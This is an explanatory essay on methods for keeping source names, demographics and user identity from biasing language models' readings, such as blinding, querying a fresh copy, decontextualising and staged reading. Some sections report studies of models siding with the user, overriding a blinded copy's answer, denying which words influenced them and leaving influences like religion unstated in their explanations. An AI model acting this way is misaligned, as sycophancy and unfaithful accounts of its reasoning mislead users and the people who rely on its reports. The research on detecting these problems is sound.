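Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, compared deleting a cue with telling the model to ignore it. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Each of their 65 scenarios calls for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship, and "yes" always favours the person. Each scenario has eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, making 520 in all. A ninth version mentions neither race nor gender and calls the person "they", and the model's answer to it is the blinded baseline.

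The scenarios came from an older collection written by a language model. Versions meant to differ only in the person's race, gender or age often differed in other ways too. For example, some versions of a scenario about a 60-year-old military recruit called the person "elderly", while others said "young". Christian and Mazor found other differences in 91% of the sets of prompts that should have differed only by race. So they rewrote each scenario as a fixed template and changed only the words for race and gender, along with the grammar that depends on them.

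Their measure is the *log-odds* of a "yes":

$$r = \ln \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}.$$

A model that gives "yes" and "no" equal probability scores 0, and one that gives "yes" 80% and "no" 20% scores ln 4, or about 1.39. The distance between an answer and the blinded answer is the absolute difference between their scores. If the blinded model is evenly split over a loan, a distance of 1.34 in the applicant's favour would raise the probability of "yes" from 50% to 79%, and a distance of 3.85 would raise it to 98%.

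Those two distances are the averages for Qwen and GPT-4.1 when the prompt included race and gender and gave no instruction about them. Christian and Mazor then tried four ways of getting the models to disregard the information:

| What the prompt added | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
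| A redacted version after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every attempt moved the answers further from the blinded ones, and asking the models to imagine not knowing moved them furthest. In the last row, the user asks the model to rewrite the scenario without race or gender, and the researchers supply a correct rewrite as the model's reply. The user then asks the model to judge only the redacted version, as if it had never seen the original. The models still answered differently than when they were given only the redacted version, and a poor redaction can't explain the difference because the supplied rewrite was correct.

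A large distance from the blinded answer doesn't always change the decision. If the blinded answer is already 99% "yes", a rise of 1.34 takes it only to 99.7%. Each scenario also has just one blinded baseline, apparently without any of the added instructions, so some of the extra distance may come from the new wording of the prompt, which could have shifted the answers even in a scenario that never mentioned race or gender. The models were therefore not necessarily more influenced by race and gender, even though the instructions failed to reproduce the blinded answer.

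### Treating groups alike and answering as if blind

The instructions that increased the distance from the blinded answer also partly reduced the models' bias between groups. This is possible because a model can treat groups alike and still give scores far from the blinded answer. Suppose the blinded score for a loan is 1. If the score rises to 4 for every applicant, the model treats all groups alike, but its distance from the blinded answer is 3. If the score is 2 for women and 0 for men, the distance is only 1, but the model favours women.

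To measure group bias, Christian and Mazor checked whether the person's race and gender helped to predict the model's answer after accounting for the blinded answer. They did for both models. Under all three simple instructions, both models still favoured Black applicants. Qwen also still favoured women when it was told to ignore race and gender or to say what it would have decided without knowing them. When the redacted version followed the original, neither race nor gender had a statistically significant effect, although the answers were still far from the blinded ones.

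An instruction can also reverse a bias. In the scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants of every race by an average of 0.67. When asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender, it favoured female applicants by 1.95.

For someone reading a disputed passage, group bias corresponds to the test of cue independence, in which one swaps the company's name on Report B and checks whether the answer changes. A model told to ignore the name might pass that test and still read the report more generously, or more harshly, than it would an anonymous copy. The cue can't have influenced the blinded answer, but that answer may still be wrong, since a model could misjudge the strength of two tests without knowing who ran them.

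Both models are old, and they had to answer in one word without reasoning first. Jhang (2026) tested newer models on a related task in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash estimated how likely an outcome was in 90 everyday situations. In separate requests, they were told the outcome and asked to set it aside and predict from the situation alone.

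People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, but these models' estimates were slightly lower than the estimates they gave without knowing the outcome. The average shortfall was at least 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the model and its settings. The models may have overcorrected, although Jhang doesn't identify a cause. Individual answers may have moved further than the average, because rises and falls can cancel out.

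People, too, can sometimes act as if they don't know something they do. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips showed 1,001 adults the solution to a game of Battleship or Hangman and had them play as if they hadn't seen it. The players matched broad features of genuine play, including the number of guesses, and their peers couldn't detect the pretence.

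### Whose side of the dispute

Christian and Mazor's second experiment tested whether models could disregard which party in a dispute was the user. They wrote 60 disputes over matters like loans, inheritance and shared housing. In one, two roommates disagree about whether to wash the dishes right after dinner or leave them to soak overnight. Each prompt gave both parties' full accounts, labelled "my side" and "their side", and asked the model who it would side with. The researchers swapped the labels and the order of the accounts but kept everything else the same.

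Both models supported a party more when that party was the user, by an average of 16.10 on the log-odds scale for Qwen and 9.34 for GPT-4.1. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 leaned the other way in a minority of them.

Some of this may reflect a preference for the word "You" rather than sycophancy. The models had to answer "You" or "Them", and "You" always meant the user's side, so a model that preferred that word, as some small models prefer "circle" to "square", would have produced the same pattern. GPT-4.1's mixed results are harder to explain this way, because a fixed preference for one word would push its answers in the same direction in every dispute.

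Instructions did little to reduce the effect in Qwen, where it stayed above 11 with every instruction. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know, reduced the effect to between 2.5 and 6.6. Telling it not to be sycophantic made it side against the user, with an average effect of −5.94. A user who adds "don't just agree with me" may therefore get a reading that is biased against them but looks independent.

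### Asking a fresh copy

A model can send a question to a copy of itself that never received a particular fact, whereas a person can't temporarily forget a fact to make a decision. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool for querying such a copy. The model writes a prompt, the tool submits it to the same model with an empty context, and the original instance reads the reply before answering the user.

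When the tool was optional and the models were told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used it in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. They almost never used it when told not to discriminate. Their redactions were incomplete. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender in the prompts it wrote for its copy, but when told to ignore them, it left in a gendered pronoun 33% of the time. Qwen left one in 78% of the time. Sometimes a model omitted the question, as if its copy could see the earlier conversation.

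The researchers therefore ran a separate test in which they wrote the redacted prompts themselves and gave the models the copy's answer. In the decisions about race and gender, both models mostly adopted that answer. Under all three instructions, the models' final answers were closer to the blinded ones than when they had no instruction or tool, and no significant group bias remained.

In the disputes, the redacted prompt replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D's side". Each model usually deferred to its own blinded copy, Qwen in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%. GPT-4.1 deferred more often when the copy had sided with the user (83%) than when it hadn't (76%), and so did Qwen, so a bias towards the user remained, though it was much smaller.

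Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", since they received the blinded answer and overrode it. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a bias towards the word "You" could also make a model override more of the answers that went against the user. But the method makes each override visible, because anyone can read the prompt that the copy received and compare the copy's answer with the final one.

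Users can avoid the problem of deference by doing the same thing by hand. If they remove the company's name from Report B, paste the rest into a new chat and use that answer, no second model can overrule it.

### Having the model rewrite the prompt

*System 2 Attention (Is Something You Might Need Too)* (Weston and Sukhbaatar, 2023) describes an earlier method in which the model does the deletion itself. The method is named after System 2, psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking. The model first extracts the question and the useful context from the user's whole prompt, leaving out the user's opinion. It then answers using only the extract.

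For example, when a user asked which American actor performs with the band Dogstar and added that it might be Johnny Depp, Meta's Llama 2 agreed that it was Depp. After the model rewrote the prompt without the guess, it correctly answered Keanu Reeves.

The researchers tested the method on 200 prompts of this kind, in which the user suggested the right answer, suggested a wrong one or doubted the right one:

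| What Llama 2 used to answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The original prompt, with the user's opinion | 62.8% |
| The original prompt and an instruction to answer without bias | 71.7% |
| The original prompt and the rewritten one | 74.5% |
| The rewritten prompt only | 80.3% |
| A clean prompt that never contained an opinion | 82.0% |

Telling the model to ignore the cue helped, but much less than deleting it. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the model was right 38% of the time with the instruction and 82% with the clean prompt. Keeping the original in view lowered accuracy by about six points. The difference is modest, but it agrees with Christian and Mazor's finding that a redacted copy is less useful when the original is still in the conversation.

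Weston and Sukhbaatar also had Llama 2 comment on arguments that the user claimed to like, dislike or have written. GPT-4 scored the comments for objectivity out of 5. The average was 2.23 when the prompt included the user's opinion, 3.0 when it didn't, and 3.82 when the prompt was rewritten. The researchers suggest that rewriting may have scored highest because it also toned down the arguments themselves, since the score rewards neutral sentiment. But someone checking whether a passage is slanted needs a version that keeps the slant.

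The method's main weakness is that the rewriter has seen the cue. If a user writes "I think this company is lying" above Report B, the model reads that remark before choosing which parts of the report to keep. Even if the model deletes the remark, the remark could still influence that choice. The second step can't correct this, because the model then has only the extract. Weston and Sukhbaatar acknowledge that the method doesn't always remove what it should, and that weaker models make mistakes when copying long passages. Newer models copy better, but they still have to read the cue to remove it. Using search-and-replace on the company's name avoids this problem, as does having a person delete the name and change nothing else.

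### What models know about their own influences

To correct for a cue, a model needs some idea of how the cue affected its answer. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, November 2026) tested this for single words, using four open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. While a model reasoned through a question, the researchers removed one earlier word at a time and checked whether the model's most likely next word changed. If it did, they showed the model the marked word and asked whether deleting it would change the next word.

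In one case, the model had written text ending in "completely safe and harmless. While they are not a". Its most likely next word was "complete", with a probability of 14.4%. When the researchers deleted the "and", the most likely next word became "significant". Yet the model answered that the deletion would make no difference.

The models denied the effect of between 10.7% and 79.7% of the words that had changed their output, depending on the model and the set of questions. In a second test, the researchers removed words from the user's prompt and measured how much the probability of the whole response changed. The models denied the influence of between 9.1% and 68.0% of the words that made a substantial difference. For this test, the researchers had told the models that common words such as "the" and "and" are almost always filler, which probably encouraged denials.

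The denials are understandable. Three of the researchers reviewed 150 words whose effect one model had denied and judged 87% of them unnecessary to the reasoning. The model may have been answering whether the word was relevant, when the question was whether it had an effect.

This is weak evidence about documents. Changing "complete" to "significant" may not change what an answer means, especially when the two words were almost equally likely. Removing one word at a time can't show what a whole paragraph contributes. A model that doesn't identify the effect of "and" may still identify "Time allowed only two tests" as having changed its reading of Report B. The four models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which the researchers couldn't test because the method needs access to a model's internal workings.

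In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on job applicants, loans and university admissions, changing one feature of an application at a time. A sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approvals by 3.7 percentage points. When the decision changed, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion as a factor. For one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debts as decisive in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

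The effects were small, and the models openly cited many of the other factors the researchers considered. But someone who read only the explanation of the loan decision would have no reason to suspect that religion played a part. Other experiments had similar results. In *Value Leakage* (2026), models whose choices of activity were biased rarely admitted the bias and instead presented their choices as random. On Substack, harrymayne1 describes an experiment in which seven models had to say what change to the input would reverse their prediction. They could nearly always name one, but it was often much larger than necessary, and they struggled to find the smallest.

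*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) found that when a model's reasoning mentioned and rejected an influence, such as the user's stated preference, the median effect on its choice was zero. When the reasoning didn't mention the influence, the effect could still be strong in individual cases. So a model that reasons before answering may sometimes disregard a cue successfully, but this is only a correlation, and models may be more likely to reject an influence that was already weak.

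A user therefore learns more by comparing the model's answers with and without the company's name than by asking the model whether the name affected its reading.

### What deletion takes with it

Blinding removes useful information when the deleted words help to explain the rest of the text. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, measured this loss on transcripts of companies' conference calls. Finance researchers often mask names and numbers in such texts so that a model can't use information from its training about how a company later fared.

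Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. The announcement may signal deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but careful cost control at a profitable technology company. Masking reduces both cases to an announcement that FIRM_1 will lay off NUMBER_1 employees.

GPT-4o-mini read each transcript and estimated the risk that the company's credit rating would be cut within a year. Its predictions were better with the original transcripts than with the masked ones. The calls took place after the model's training data ended, so it can't have memorized the outcomes. Leaving numbers unmasked, or the names of companies and people, recovered more of the lost information than leaving place names unmasked.

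The researchers also had the model quote a passage in support of each judgement. They attribute about 41% of the loss to evidence that had disappeared or that the model had replaced with another passage, and the other 59% to passages that the model still quoted but now read differently. Masking can therefore change how the model reads sentences that were not masked.

The same software would seriously damage the two safety reports. It would change "We ran 4,000 tests" to "We ran NUMBER_1 tests", and a model could no longer tell how much testing supported the claim. Someone who wants to hide a report's source should mask the names and keep the numbers. But even names can carry information a reader needs. A party's name, for example, can show what a vague sentence about immigrants means.

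### Clues that remain

Deleting a name doesn't always hide the source. Wu and colleagues cite work by Lopez-Lira and others, who found that models can often reconstruct masked companies and dates from the surrounding text. A user could then lose information to the masking without gaining the intended protection.

The pronouns in GPT-4.1's redactions are a simple example. A prompt that never states a person's gender still reveals it by referring to "her application". In a safety report, the name of the AI system, a link, a job title or a term that only one company uses can likewise identify the company. Replacing the company's name with "the developer" does little if the next line names its best-known product.

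Style is harder to remove. Models can sometimes identify an author from the text alone. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that this depends heavily on how familiar the model is with the person's writing. It works mainly for people who have published a lot, and rarely for unknown ones. A model may therefore be more likely to identify the author of an unsigned passage if it was written by a famous columnist than by a junior employee.

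A model can recover the whole context of a passage from famous wording. In an informal test, a user gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sentence beginning "I don't know half of you half as well as I should like", from Bilbo's farewell speech in *The Fellowship of the Ring*, without mentioning the book or the speaker. Claude associated the sentence with Bilbo and the Shire, and described it as a goodbye from someone about to disappear, although the sentence doesn't mention leaving.

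In that case the model recognised the context, which made its reading more faithful to the book but meant that removing the source had failed. The result could be less welcome with a disputed sentence. If newspapers quoted the sentence and argued about it before the model's training ended, the model may have learned the argument too. The dispute could then still affect its reading when someone pastes the sentence alone into a new chat.

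## Rewriting a passage to stand alone, reading in stages and comparing conditions

Even with the company's name hidden, the model still has to read a whole report. *Decontextualisation* shortens the input by rewriting the target sentence to include whatever it needs from the report, so that it keeps its meaning when read alone. The model then reads only the rewritten sentence.

*Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) defines what it means to rewrite a sentence *s*, which follows some context *c*, so that it stands alone. The rewrite is valid if readers can interpret it without any context and it has the same truth-conditional meaning as *s* has in *c*. Truth-conditional meaning is what has to be the case for a sentence to be true, and it excludes *implicature*, which is what a speaker suggests without saying it.

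Suppose someone asks whether Croatia's football team has ever won the World Cup, and a friend replies that their best result so far was reaching the 2018 final. A valid rewrite of the reply has to name Croatia and the World Cup. It doesn't have to preserve the implication that Croatia has never won, even though that answers the question.

Choi and colleagues allow only small edits:

| Edit | Example |
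|---|---|
| Replace a pronoun or description | "The copper statue" becomes "The Statue of Liberty" |
| Complete a name | "Meg" becomes "Megan 'Meg' Griffin" |
| Remove a linking phrase | "For instance" disappears |
| Add a modifier to a noun | "All fights" becomes "all fights in the Ultimate Fighting Championship" |
| Add a phrase that limits the whole sentence | "At the 2018 Cannes Film Festival" |
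| Add helpful background (optional) | "Charles Darwin" becomes "Charles Darwin, an English naturalist and biologist" |

Annotators saw a Wikipedia page with one sentence marked. Of the 11,290 sentences in the training set, they left 31% unchanged, rewrote 60% and judged that the other 9% could not stand alone even with small edits. These last sentences were often part of a story or relied heavily on the sentences just before them.

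Disputed passages are probably harder to rewrite. The researchers chose Wikipedia after news and literary writing proved much harder in a pilot, and they expected trouble with social media posts, which depend on very specific social settings. Even on Wikipedia, annotators agreed only 85% of the time about whether a sentence could stand alone, and a program that always answered "yes" would have matched them 88% of the time.

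### Three rewrites of the same sentence

Suppose the AI system in Report B is called Lumen. All of these rewrites of "We found no evidence that the model deceived users" are defensible:

| Rewrite | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Report B's authors found no evidence that Lumen deceived users. | Names only |
| In two tests, Report B's authors found no evidence that Lumen deceived users. | Names and a limit on the claim |
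| Report B's authors, who had time for only two tests, found no evidence that Lumen deceived users. | Names and background |

The names-only version satisfies the definition, because the number of tests doesn't affect whether the sentence is true. Report A's sentence would come out the same apart from the names, so a valid rewrite can mislead just as the isolated sentence did.

Adding the number of tests fixes this, but whoever rewrites the sentence has to decide to add it and choose how to word it. "In two tests" sounds like a plain description of the method, while "who had time for only two tests" sounds like a criticism or an excuse. A model that sees only the rewrite gets the framing the rewriter chose, without the alternatives.

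The annotators faced the same choice in harmless cases. One expanded "the competition" to "the American Baking Competition", and another also explained that it was a reality television series. Two of the researchers checked a sample of rewrites and judged 78.5% of the human ones and 67.5% of the best model's sufficient and correct. That model is now old, but the human figure suggests the task itself is hard.

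### Claims for fact-checkers

Fact-checkers also take sentences out of documents. Deng, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking*, describe a program that picks a document's central sentences, generates questions about anything unclear in them, answers those questions from the document and rewrites the sentences to include the answers. It scores how worthwhile each sentence is to check only after this rewriting, because a sentence that seems trivial alone can become worth checking once the missing context is added.

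In one news article, the program expanded "Bird" to "California scooter sharing start-up Bird". That wouldn't change whether the claim is true, but it helps a search tool avoid articles about birds. Across the test set, Deng and colleagues found that enriched claims improved the precision of evidence retrieval by an average of 1.08 points. The gain is small, and it doesn't measure how often the true-or-false verdict would change.

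The scooter article shows how the choice of claim could change a verdict. In the program's sentence, Bird was scrapping "thousands" of scooters and closing in "the majority of the region", according to five people. A professional fact-checking organisation had checked the claim that Bird was shutting down service in the Middle East, with as many as 10,000 scooters scrapped. If Bird had kept operating in one country, the program's version could still be true, but the fact-checkers' version would be at best partly true. The article supports both versions, since it also states that Bird closed its entire Middle East operation.

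A newer method leaves more of the selection to a language model. In *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (Deng, Chen and Vlachos, 2025), the model splits the text into short units of meaning, marks the unclear ones in the target sentence, and picks units from elsewhere to clarify them. With this method, GPT-4o's score for matching human additions and deletions rose from 0.373 to 0.499. A model trained on about 11,000 human rewrites scored 0.522. When another model had to combine several passages to answer a question, rewritten evidence improved its answers by 1.58 points, another modest gain.

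The newer method can also add more than a reader needs. For the sentence about the copper statue, it inserted the statue's name and its island, harbour, city and country. The extra geography is harmless, but a model might just as easily describe Report B's publisher as "a company facing two lawsuits". The model doing the rewriting has already read everything that might bias its choice of details, as has a model that rewrites a prompt to remove the user's opinion.

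A user can see that choice by asking for two or three different rewrites, with the line of the document that supports each addition. If the model reads the rewrites differently, the added words are affecting its interpretation.

### Evidence first, context later

Forensic examiners face a similar problem, because they need some information about a case, but case information can also bias them. In a study cited in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements of the same prints after being led to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi.

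One remedy is to control when the examiner learns each fact. The original proposal, *Sequential Unmasking*, was for DNA analysis. A case manager who knows the background decides what to test, and the analyst interprets the results without seeing irrelevant information.

Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, made this stricter with a procedure called *linear sequential unmasking*. The examiner studies the trace from the crime scene and records a judgement and a level of confidence before seeing the suspect's sample. The examiner may still revise the first judgement, but has to record every change and stay within limits. A laboratory might cap the number of changes, allow additions but no deletions, or have a second examiner who doesn't know the context review any change to a confident judgement.

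The limits are there because, as Dror and colleagues acknowledge, recording a change doesn't remove bias and only makes it easier to see that bias might have caused the change. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version of the method that starts with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory moved towards a linear approach partly because investigators had found circular reasoning behind its mistaken identification of a man named Mayfield.

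For a disputed passage, the user could show the model the target sentence first, then the rest of the report with names masked, then the publisher's name, and finally the dispute, if the model needs to know about it. At each stage, the user would record the model's reading, its stated confidence and the reason for any change.

Unlike a fingerprint, an isolated sentence is only part of the evidence. If a model confidently calls Report B's sentence reassuring and then reads about the two tests, a rule against changing confident judgements would prevent it from correcting its mistake. It makes more sense to treat the whole masked report as the evidence, let the model revise its reading freely until it has read all of it, and apply the limits only once the publisher's name appears.

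### Whether staging protects the final judgement

Experiments with people give little support for simply delaying the biasing information. In *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025), 308 people, most of them inexperienced at the task, assessed a fictional sex offender's risk of reoffending. They applied a standard checklist based on his age and criminal record, learned that it put his risk below average, and then decided whether to depart from that result. Some also read details irrelevant to the checklist, such as his lack of empathy for the victim.

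| When participants saw the irrelevant details | Share who departed from the checklist |
|---|---|
| Never | 48% |
| Before using the checklist | 76% |
| After using the checklist | 72% |

Nearly all the departures were towards a higher risk. Everybody had received the correct checklist result, so the experiment tested whether starting with a sound judgement keeps the final one sound, and starting that way hardly helped.

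Kukucka and Quigley-McBride, who support the method, objected that irrelevant information should be withheld altogether instead of shown later. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, reply that psychologists who assess offenders get little guidance about what to leave out, and often use irrelevant information. They accept that the experiment tested only the order of information. Participants didn't have to log or limit their changes, and trained experts might have behaved differently.

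*Blind to the Truth?* reports a similar result with 467 people who scored a victim's statement on four specific criteria and then judged its overall credibility. Information about the case had no effect on the four scores but strongly biased the overall judgement, even when they received it after scoring. This is a reason to keep the early answers to narrow questions as separate results when reading a passage in stages, because the final verdict may not reflect them.

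Nobody appears to have tested the full procedure with language models. The closest experiment is in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 read six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one part suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence. The researchers varied the order of the parts and whether the model rated guilt only at the end or also halfway through.

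Both the order and the halfway rating affected GPT-4o's final ratings, and GPT-5.2 showed similar but weaker effects. Prompts that stressed legal expertise or careful deliberation didn't reliably help. Asking a model for a provisional reading may therefore change its next reading, even though the provisional one adds no evidence.

Earlier answers can also affect later ones when the items are unrelated. In *AMEL* (2026), three small models judged 21 items in a single conversation. When items that called for "yes" and "no" were mixed, the answers shifted towards "no" overall. In another version, the items ran from clear "yes" cases to clear "no" cases, and the probability of "no" rose from 0.07 to 1 by the fourteenth item. Correct answers would also have moved from "yes" to "no", so the rise is not clear evidence of bias.

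A user can avoid such carry-over by starting a new chat for each stage. The log of changes then becomes a comparison between separate conditions.

### The document and the source, varied separately

A user can separate the effects of the surrounding text and the source cue by testing the sentence with both, with each one alone, and with neither. In this invented example, the user asks about Report B's sentence in 50 new chats for each combination, always in the same words, and counts the share of answers that call the sentence reassuring. One answer in the condition with only the sentence and its source is mixed and counts as half.

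| | No source named | Source named |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Whole report | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Each share would vary somewhat if the user repeated the 50 runs. For a share *p*, the standard error, which measures this variation, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{50}}.$$

The standard error of a difference between two independent shares is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The *interaction* is how much the source's effect changes when the report is present.

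| Comparison | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the report, no source named | 0.40 − 0.80 = −0.40 | 0.09 |
| Adding the report, source named | 0.38 − 0.55 = −0.17 | 0.10 |
| Naming the source, sentence only | 0.55 − 0.80 = −0.25 | 0.09 |
| Naming the source, whole report | 0.38 − 0.40 = −0.02 | 0.10 |
| Interaction | −0.02 − (−0.25) = 0.23 | 0.13 |

On average, adding the report lowers the share by 0.285 and naming the source lowers it by 0.135, each with a standard error of 0.07. The average for the source is a poor summary because naming it seems to lower the share a lot without the report and hardly at all with it.

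Even that pattern is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the interaction, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from −0.03 to 0.49 and so includes zero. If the true interaction is 0.23, the user would need about 130 runs per combination for an 80% chance of detecting it. With the report in view, the interval for the name's effect runs from −0.21 to 0.17, so the user hasn't shown that the name makes no difference there.

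If the pattern is real, the model may have used the publisher's name as a substitute for the missing text. For example, if the publisher is known for quick, cheap reviews, a model that sees only the sentence and the name can guess that there were few tests. Once the report gives the number of tests, the name adds no further information. The earlier example of averaging over possible documents showed a similar fall when well-tested reports became less likely.

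A prejudice could produce the same four numbers if the model distrusts the company for no good reason and the report's text outweighs that distrust. To tell these explanations apart, the user could add the line "Time allowed only two tests" to the isolated sentence and run it with and without the company's name. If the line removes the name's effect, the model was probably using the name as a substitute for that information. Another control replaces the report with an unrelated text of the same length, since extra length can affect a model by itself.

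### What fifty runs can't show

The standard errors reflect how much the model's answers to these exact prompts vary by chance. With 5,000 runs per combination they would be tiny, but the user would still have tested only one sentence. The name might have no effect, or the opposite effect, in a different sentence.

Suppose the source's effect varies between sentences with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the user wants to estimate the average effect for sentences of this kind. With 50 runs per condition on one sentence, the standard error for that average is

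$$\sqrt{0.20^2 + 0.09^2} \approx 0.22.$$

If the user divides the same 100 requests among 50 different sentences, asking about each once with the name and once without, the standard error falls to about 0.095. This wider sample is better for learning how the model treats source names in general, while repeated runs are the right choice for someone who cares only about this sentence. Bessis and colleagues used independent trials in a similar design, but with six cases they too had a narrow basis for generalizing.

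We also can't tell from the numbers which cues should count. The fall of 0.25 could reflect a sensible inference from the publisher's record or an unfair reaction to its name, depending partly on what the user asked. The table doesn't show which answer is right either. Even a share of 0.38 may be too high, since the sentence is based on only two tests.

### Measuring how far context moves an answer

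The differences in the table work well when there are only two possible answers. For longer lists, researchers have developed more general measures. Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, discuss an earlier *persuasion score*, which compares the probabilities of all the answers before and after adding a context. If *q* is the question with the target sentence and *c* is the added context, the score is

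$$\sum_a p(a \mid c, q)\,\ln \frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)}.$$

In the invented example, adding the report to the bare sentence scores 0.38, and adding only the name scores 0.16. Adding the name when the report is already there scores less than 0.001. The score is never negative, so it doesn't show the direction of a change. A context that moves the share of reassuring answers from 0.5 to 0.8 scores 0.19, and so does one that moves it from 0.5 to 0.2.

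Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose a *targeted persuasion score*, which measures how far the context moves the model towards a chosen set of probabilities, σ:

$$W\big(p(\cdot \mid q), \sigma\big) - W\big(p(\cdot \mid c, q), \sigma\big).$$

*W* is the smallest total of probability moved times distance needed to turn one set of probabilities into the other, given a distance between each pair of answers. If the target gives "not reassuring" a probability of 1, adding the report scores 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. With a five-point scale, the user can make the distance from "very reassuring" to "fairly reassuring" smaller than the distance from "very reassuring" to "worrying".

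This measure can detect changes that don't show in the model's most likely answer. The researchers gave models nine positive reviews and one negative review of a film, and asked for a rating. The negative review had more influence at the beginning or end than in the middle, but this pattern didn't show in the most likely rating.

They also tested sentences from the British party manifestos that experts had placed on a left-right scale. Detailed definitions moved a small model's placements closer to the experts' by an average of only 0.016 on economic sentences and 0.011 on social ones. Five labelled examples moved them 0.062 closer on social sentences but 0.072 further away on economic ones. Adding instructions to a prompt can change individual readings without bringing them much closer to expert judgement.

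Calculating either score requires a fixed list of answers and the model's probability for each one. A chatbot user can estimate these probabilities from the share of repeated runs that give each answer, as in the table.

None of these measures identifies which line of a report made the difference. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, find out by deleting random sets of sentences from the context and recalculating the probability, *f*, that the model would give its original answer. They then fit the equation

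$$\ln\frac{f}{1-f} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight $w_i$ estimates how much that sentence raised or lowered the log-odds of the answer. The fitting method favours solutions in which most weights are zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. For a text of 98 sentences about the weather in Antarctica, 32 rounds of deletion were enough, and two sentences turned out to be mainly responsible for the answer.

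Suppose a model has read all of Report B and still calls the target sentence reassuring. If "Time allowed only two tests" has a clearly negative weight, the line counted against that answer but not enough to change it. A weight near zero suggests that the model didn't use the line. A chatbot user can run a rough version of this test by deleting the line and asking again in several new chats.

The weights show what influenced an answer, not whether the influence was justified, so a sentence that the model misread can get a high weight. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish text that caused an answer from text that supports it. A single weight can also hide an interaction. If the publisher's name matters only when the number of tests is missing, as in the invented example, its weight will fall between its effect with that number and its effect without it.
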